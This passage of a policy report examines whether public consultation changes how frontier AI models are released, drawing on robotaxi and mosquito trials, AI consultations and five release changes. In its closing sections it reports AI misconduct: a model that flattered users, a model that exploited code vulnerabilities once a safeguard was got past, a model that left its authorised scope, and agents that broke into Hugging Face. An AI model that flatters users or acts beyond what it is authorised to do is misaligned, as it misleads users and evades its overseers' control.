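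The trial then took more than four years to begin, mostly for other reasons. The federal assessment of Key Haven no longer matched the plan after the move. The EPA also took over responsibility for such mosquitoes in 2017, and Oxitec switched to a new strain in which only the female offspring die, while males survive and carry the gene for a few more generations. Opponents could fairly say that voters in 2016 had not been asked about the new strain.

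The EPA invited comments on the new strain in 2019. The usual count is 31,174 against and 56 in favour, but the agency approved the trial on 1 May 2020. Anyone in the country could comment, including campaign supporters who lived far from the Keys, so the approval doesn't show that the agency disregarded residents' views. The 2016 referendum was much better evidence of what residents thought at the time.

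The permit required Oxitec to monitor the insects and keep releases at least 500 metres from likely sources of tetracycline, such as sewage works and citrus groves, because the antibiotic lets the female offspring survive. Critics had raised this risk, but the agency's scientists would probably have identified it anyway, since it follows from how the insect works. The federal comments therefore score somewhere from 0 to 2.

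Florida's agriculture department also consented, and in August 2020 the district's board voted 4 to 1 to allow the release of up to 750 million mosquitoes over two years. Releases began in spring 2021 on the islands of Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key. Oxitec says that it released about 5 million mosquitoes in the first season, less than 1 per cent of the limit, and that the gene disappeared from the wild population within two or three months. The EPA extended the permit in 2022.

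### Whether, where, how or when

| Case | Whether | Where | How | When | Outcome scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise and Waymo, 2023 | No | No | Only wording | Yes, about six weeks | 1 |
| Waymo, 2024 and 2025 | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Waymo, 2026 | No | No | Perhaps more detail on disruptions | Perhaps | 1, influence unproven |
| Florida Keys referendums, 2016 | No | Yes | No | Partly, since the new site needed a new assessment | 3 |
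| Federal comments on the mosquitoes, 2019 | No | No | Unclear | No sign of it | 0 to 2 |

The public did not prevent a release in any of these five cases. The strongest effect came from the only procedure in which people answered a simple question before the authority had committed to going ahead. That procedure was also a vote, with a majority that elected board members would have found awkward to ignore, so the early timing may not fully explain the effect. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the timing from that of the vote.

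### What carries over to frontier AI

The lesson about standards applies best to frontier AI. Public comment between stages can change little if the authority set its test for the next stage before the first began and the test ignores what happened in the first. Model M's second gate requires that all serious incidents from stage 1 be resolved, so the kind of evidence San Francisco collected would count. The regulator would also need the power to tighten a gate when a stage reveals an unforeseen kind of harm.

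Evidence like San Francisco's would be much harder to obtain for an AI model. When a robotaxi stalls across a tram line, dozens of people see it and somebody calls the emergency services, so the city had its own records. Misuse of an AI model happens in private accounts on the developer's servers, so outsiders would usually learn of it only from the developer. Cruise's edited video is a reason not to rely on developers' disclosures. Model M's regulator should therefore receive incident reports directly from the 50 organisations as well as from the developer, and publish as much of them as security allows.

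Location is the feature of these trials that applies least well to frontier AI. Key Haven's residents could get the trial moved, but leaving a country or an industry out of stage 1 of an AI deployment does not protect people there from an attack launched from elsewhere. It would also be hard to decide who should vote, since even in the Keys a community of a few hundred households disagreed with the county as a whole.

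All these releases also needed a licence, which no current regime requires for a frontier model. The licence mattered most after the accident, when the DMV could stop Cruise's driverless cars immediately without first proving its case in court. A regulator with the same power could stop a hosted model just as quickly. Published weights would be even harder to take back than Oxitec's mosquitoes, whose inserted gene is designed to die out.

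## Evidence from AI: consultations held, and what has changed release plans

No frontier developer or government is known to have asked the public to comment on the release plan for a particular AI model, the way California did with robotaxis. They have consulted people on related questions, mainly how a chatbot should behave and what general rules developers should follow. Several releases changed in 2025 and 2026, but none of the best-known changes resulted from a formal consultation.

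### Four consultations on AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The rules would form a constitution, Anthropic's term for the written principles it uses to train a model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the answers into a working model.

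The participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and ideas that a constitution could not put into effect.

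To choose among the statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the chance that a random member of one group would agree with it by the chance that a random member of the other would. If 90 per cent of each group agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 98 per cent of one group agreed but only 60 per cent of the other, it was 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the first statement would be included, but the second would be left out despite majority support in both groups. This rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted but excludes contentious statements.

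Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The two texts shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other in maths and language. Human raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by a barely significant margin. Because only the constitutions differed, this experiment isolates the effect of public input better than any of the studies of environmental assessment or rulemaking.

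But this research measured the effect on an experimental model, not on a product Anthropic sold. The documented effect on a product is much smaller. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the models' constitution.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed the public to compare their preferences with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts each, without reading the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement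 may therefore come from the model's training and not from the Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposals for its internal review, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It is hard to say how many of the adopted changes resulted from the consultation, because the review also considered product changes that were already under way. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to check that its proposals matched what they had meant. It also says that one of its main goals was to increase the legitimacy of the way it shapes its models. That goal is acceptable, but a company can achieve it without changing anything, for instance by announcing the 80 per cent agreement.

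The consultation also came late. OpenAI says the prompts covered principles in the February 2025 version of the Spec, so people were reacting to a text already in force.

Governments have consulted on general policy. In February 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked whether the government should restrict models with openly available weights. It allowed 30 days for comment and received more than 300 comments, including the one in which OpenAI explained why it stages its releases. In July, the agency recommended monitoring the risks but not restricting open weights for the time being. It had consulted before taking a position, the timing that looked most promising in the studies of rulemaking. But there was no draft, and no record of what the agency would have recommended without the comments, so outsiders cannot tell what they changed.

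The drafts of the EU's Code of Practice show what changed during the consultation, but not whose arguments led to the changes. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to a list of further risks to consider, and it remained there in the final text. Campaigners objected, while the companies that would have to comply had their own workshops with the drafters.

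| Consultation | Who took part | Question | Stage | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Which principles should a chatbot follow? | After Anthropic had its own constitution | A less biased experimental model, and later one principle for Claude 3 |
| NTIA, 2024 | More than 300 commenters | Should the government restrict open weights? | Before the agency took a position | None that outsiders can measure |
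| EU Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025 | Nearly 1,000 participants | What should developers do to comply with the law? | Three successive drafts | Discrimination no longer on the compulsory list |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers is best? | After publication of the Model Spec | Some revisions to the Spec |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises could influence what a model refuses to do, which is one of the safeguards in a deployment plan, but not who gets access, how long each stage lasts or the conditions for opening the next one. A participant who thought hospitals needed more time to prepare for Model M would have had no way to raise that concern in either exercise.

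NTIA's inquiry came closest to addressing a specific release, but it concerned open models in general. On 23 July 2024, a week before the agency published its recommendations, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open model. People who had responded to the inquiry had no say in that release, which nobody could reverse.

### How rarely developers consult on risk

Developers could also ask the public how much risk is acceptable and apply the answer to every release, but there is little sign that they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion covers public consultation, or guidance from regulators, on a company's risk tolerance, the most risk it is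 willing to accept. Eleven companies scored 0 per cent on it. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent, but for drawing on research and on information shared in industry forums, neither of which involves the public.

Companies have little incentive to improve this score, because even perfect public consultation would barely move them up the ranking. Under the study's weights, the criterion counts for 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.2 × 0.5, or just under 0.9 per cent of the total.

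The frameworks also give people little to comment on. None of the companies says what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, calls harm severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it held back a model. No company scored above 10 per cent for numerical limits on its safeguards against misuse. Model M's filters have to stop 95 per cent of harmful requests, and a commenter can argue that this is too low, but a promise to reduce risk to "moderate levels" is much harder to dispute.

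Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than practice. A company may consult people without writing it down, or may fail to do what it has written. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its test results), although it had promised in its framework to share such results. The scores are also a little old, and Anthropic's is for a May 2025 version that the company replaced in February 2026. Even so, a company with a regular procedure for consulting the public about risk would have good reason to mention it.

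Public consultations were also rare in a wider survey of AI projects. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collected 131 projects in which the people affected had some documented way to influence an AI system. Only 6 were public consultations, compared with 39 led by communities and 26 based on joint design. People took part in defining the problem in 85 projects, but at the deployment stage in only 33.

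These figures describe the wider field better than they describe frontier developers. The collection concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects, such as city registers of algorithms and tools for minority languages. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and he warns that the collection is not a census. His definition may also lower the count, because it excludes projects whose participants could not influence a decision, which would rule out many consultations. "Deployment" here usually means a city or charity using a tool, which differs considerably from releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people.

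### Why companies do not ask

Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that participation at the companies was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting impact. Although most interviewees were already interested in participation, they struggled to name participatory projects at their own companies. The consultations they described were usually with experts, not members of the public.

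The interviewees gave several reasons. Participation takes money and time, and few staff have the skills for it. Nobody in particular is responsible for it, and the people who take it on get little credit. Companies see little benefit in publishing what they learn, and some treat their methods as trade secrets. One interviewee doubted that bad publicity would force a change, because years of hostile headlines about the industry had not hurt share prices or revenue.

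The same interviewee recalled a well-funded project in which the researchers were told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. This is a single anecdote about an anonymous company, but it is a clear example of legitimation, because the company wanted the public to agree with a position it had already chosen.

Interviewees found it hard to consult people about general-purpose systems, whose uses are unclear, but this obstacle would be smaller for a review of a deployment plan. A project that asked members of the public about the benefits and harms of AI models at a high level lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Product teams asked about something specific and got clearer answers. A plan with dates and gates lets reviewers ask many specific questions, such as "Can your hospital install the repairs before the model goes on general sale?", instead of broad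 ones like "What should we worry about with Model M?"

The interviews predate both companies' surveys and most of today's frontier products, so the industry may have improved since, though its incentives have probably changed less. Most interviewees thought some regulation would be needed, and two suggested the US rules for medical devices as a model because those rules provide for patient involvement.

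### What changed five releases

Developers do change their releases, sometimes within days. ChatGPT users prompted two such changes in 2025. In late April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, after its own checks confirmed the problem.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model. The next day Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers, and OpenAI did so within days. This change passes all four attribution tests. Users asked for exactly this, OpenAI had plainly not planned it, Altman gave the users' reason for it, and no court, regulator, incident or rival explains it better. It rates a 3 on the outcome scale because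 GPT-5 stayed on the market and only the terms of the changeover were different.

The clearest case of public influence on a frontier release was a protest by customers, who could cancel their subscriptions, rather than a consultation. The protest didn't make anyone safer. Users wanted GPT-4o back largely for its warmth, the quality that had caused problems in April. The protest also only delayed the change, and OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

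The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 instead came after researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to TechCentral. Anthropic said they had simply asked the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same, but the Commerce Department's export-control order still required it to switch off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

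Sources disagree about how long the suspension lasted. The department issued the order on 12 June and lifted it on 30 June, 18 days later. De Mooy's figure of 19 days apparently counts both dates. TechCentral's figure of two weeks is consistent with the date on which trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5. On any of these counts, the suspension rates a 4 while it lasted, and it was caused by a government order.

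Information from outside the developer led to the order, though. If a security researcher found the same weakness during a public review of Model M, they would be doing what Amazon's researchers did, but the developer could answer in public and the regulator would have to give reasons. Neither happened in June. Anthropic said its negotiation with the government had no rules, protocol or playbook. De Mooy notes that customers who had built services on the models learned without warning that the government could switch off a critical supplier.

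The industry responded by asking for a more orderly procedure. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Independent technical experts would form a majority of its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. TechCentral's account mentions no role for the wider public. It also quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, who warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" and lets governments appear to be doing something.

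GPT-5.6 was treated similarly but less severely when OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request. De Mooy describes this as a two-week gated rollout, though the reported dates, 26 June to 8 July, are 12 days apart. The change rates a 3 because it added a stage, and Altman's statement that he had planned an open launch is good evidence that the request caused it. De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the review period began, what could extend it or what would happen when it ended.

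On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The next day, scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but could not check it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that OpenAI had not said publicly what "scope" and "authorisation" meant, and he called for independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

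Internal tests reportedly led to the decision, though a company can respond to a bad result in several ways. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and public and official attention may have made the company more willing to stop. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up. The system card for GPT-6.2 is dated 17 November, 50 days after the newspaper's report. If GPT-6.2 is essentially GPT-6.1 with the fault repaired, OpenAI only delayed the release, and the decision rates a 3 instead of a 4.

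| Release | What changed | When | Immediate cause | Outcome scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew it | Three days after release | Users' complaints, confirmed by internal checks | 4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers | Within days of launch | Users' protest | 3 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic suspended access for 18 or 19 days | Days after launch | Export-control order | 4, temporarily |
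| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI added a limited first stage | Before launch | Government request | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the public release | Before launch | Internal tests | 4, or 3 if GPT-6.2 is a repaired version |

Since there was no consultation in these cases, the scores compare what happened with what the developer had meant to do.

### What can be learned from the causes

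The table gives no reason to raise or lower an estimate of how well consultation works. Governments, customers and internal tests account for every row, but a cause can appear in the table only if somebody has tried it, and nobody has held a formal consultation. Suppose that a formal consultation would change 40 per cent of release plans. If regulators had held five and none had changed a plan, that would be fairly strong evidence against the 40 per cent figure, because it would happen only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). With no consultations, the chance of seeing no changes is 1, however effective consultation would be.

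The lack of consultations on releases is evidence about their value to developers, but much weaker evidence about their value to others, such as a hospital. Developers know how to run a consultation, as Anthropic and OpenAI have demonstrated, and perhaps they have chosen not to run one on a release because they expect to learn nothing. But the interviews suggest other explanations, including cost, unclear responsibility and the lack of any reward. A company also bears all the delay from a consultation, while most of the benefit of catching a flaw may go to other people.

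The table is also unrepresentative of releases as a whole because it contains well-known cases, and a change becomes well known when it is dramatic or somebody complains. If a developer quietly lengthened a test phase because a partner had raised a concern, nobody outside would hear of it. The table also omits releases that went ahead unchanged despite protests, so it cannot show how often user pressure succeeds.

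The table is better evidence on whether anyone can still change a release late. In every row, the developer changed course shortly before the launch or within days of it, after training the model and in some cases after customers had begun to use it. The usual objection that a frontier release moves too fast for outsiders to affect it is therefore too strong. However, the developers hosted all of these models themselves, and they could not have made any of these changes if the weights had already been public.

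In each case, whoever raised the problem had some power over the release or reached someone who did. The Commerce Department could issue an order, ChatGPT's customers could stop paying, and OpenAI's managers could cancel the launch. People who only send comments have no such power, unless a law requires someone who can stop a release to read and answer them.
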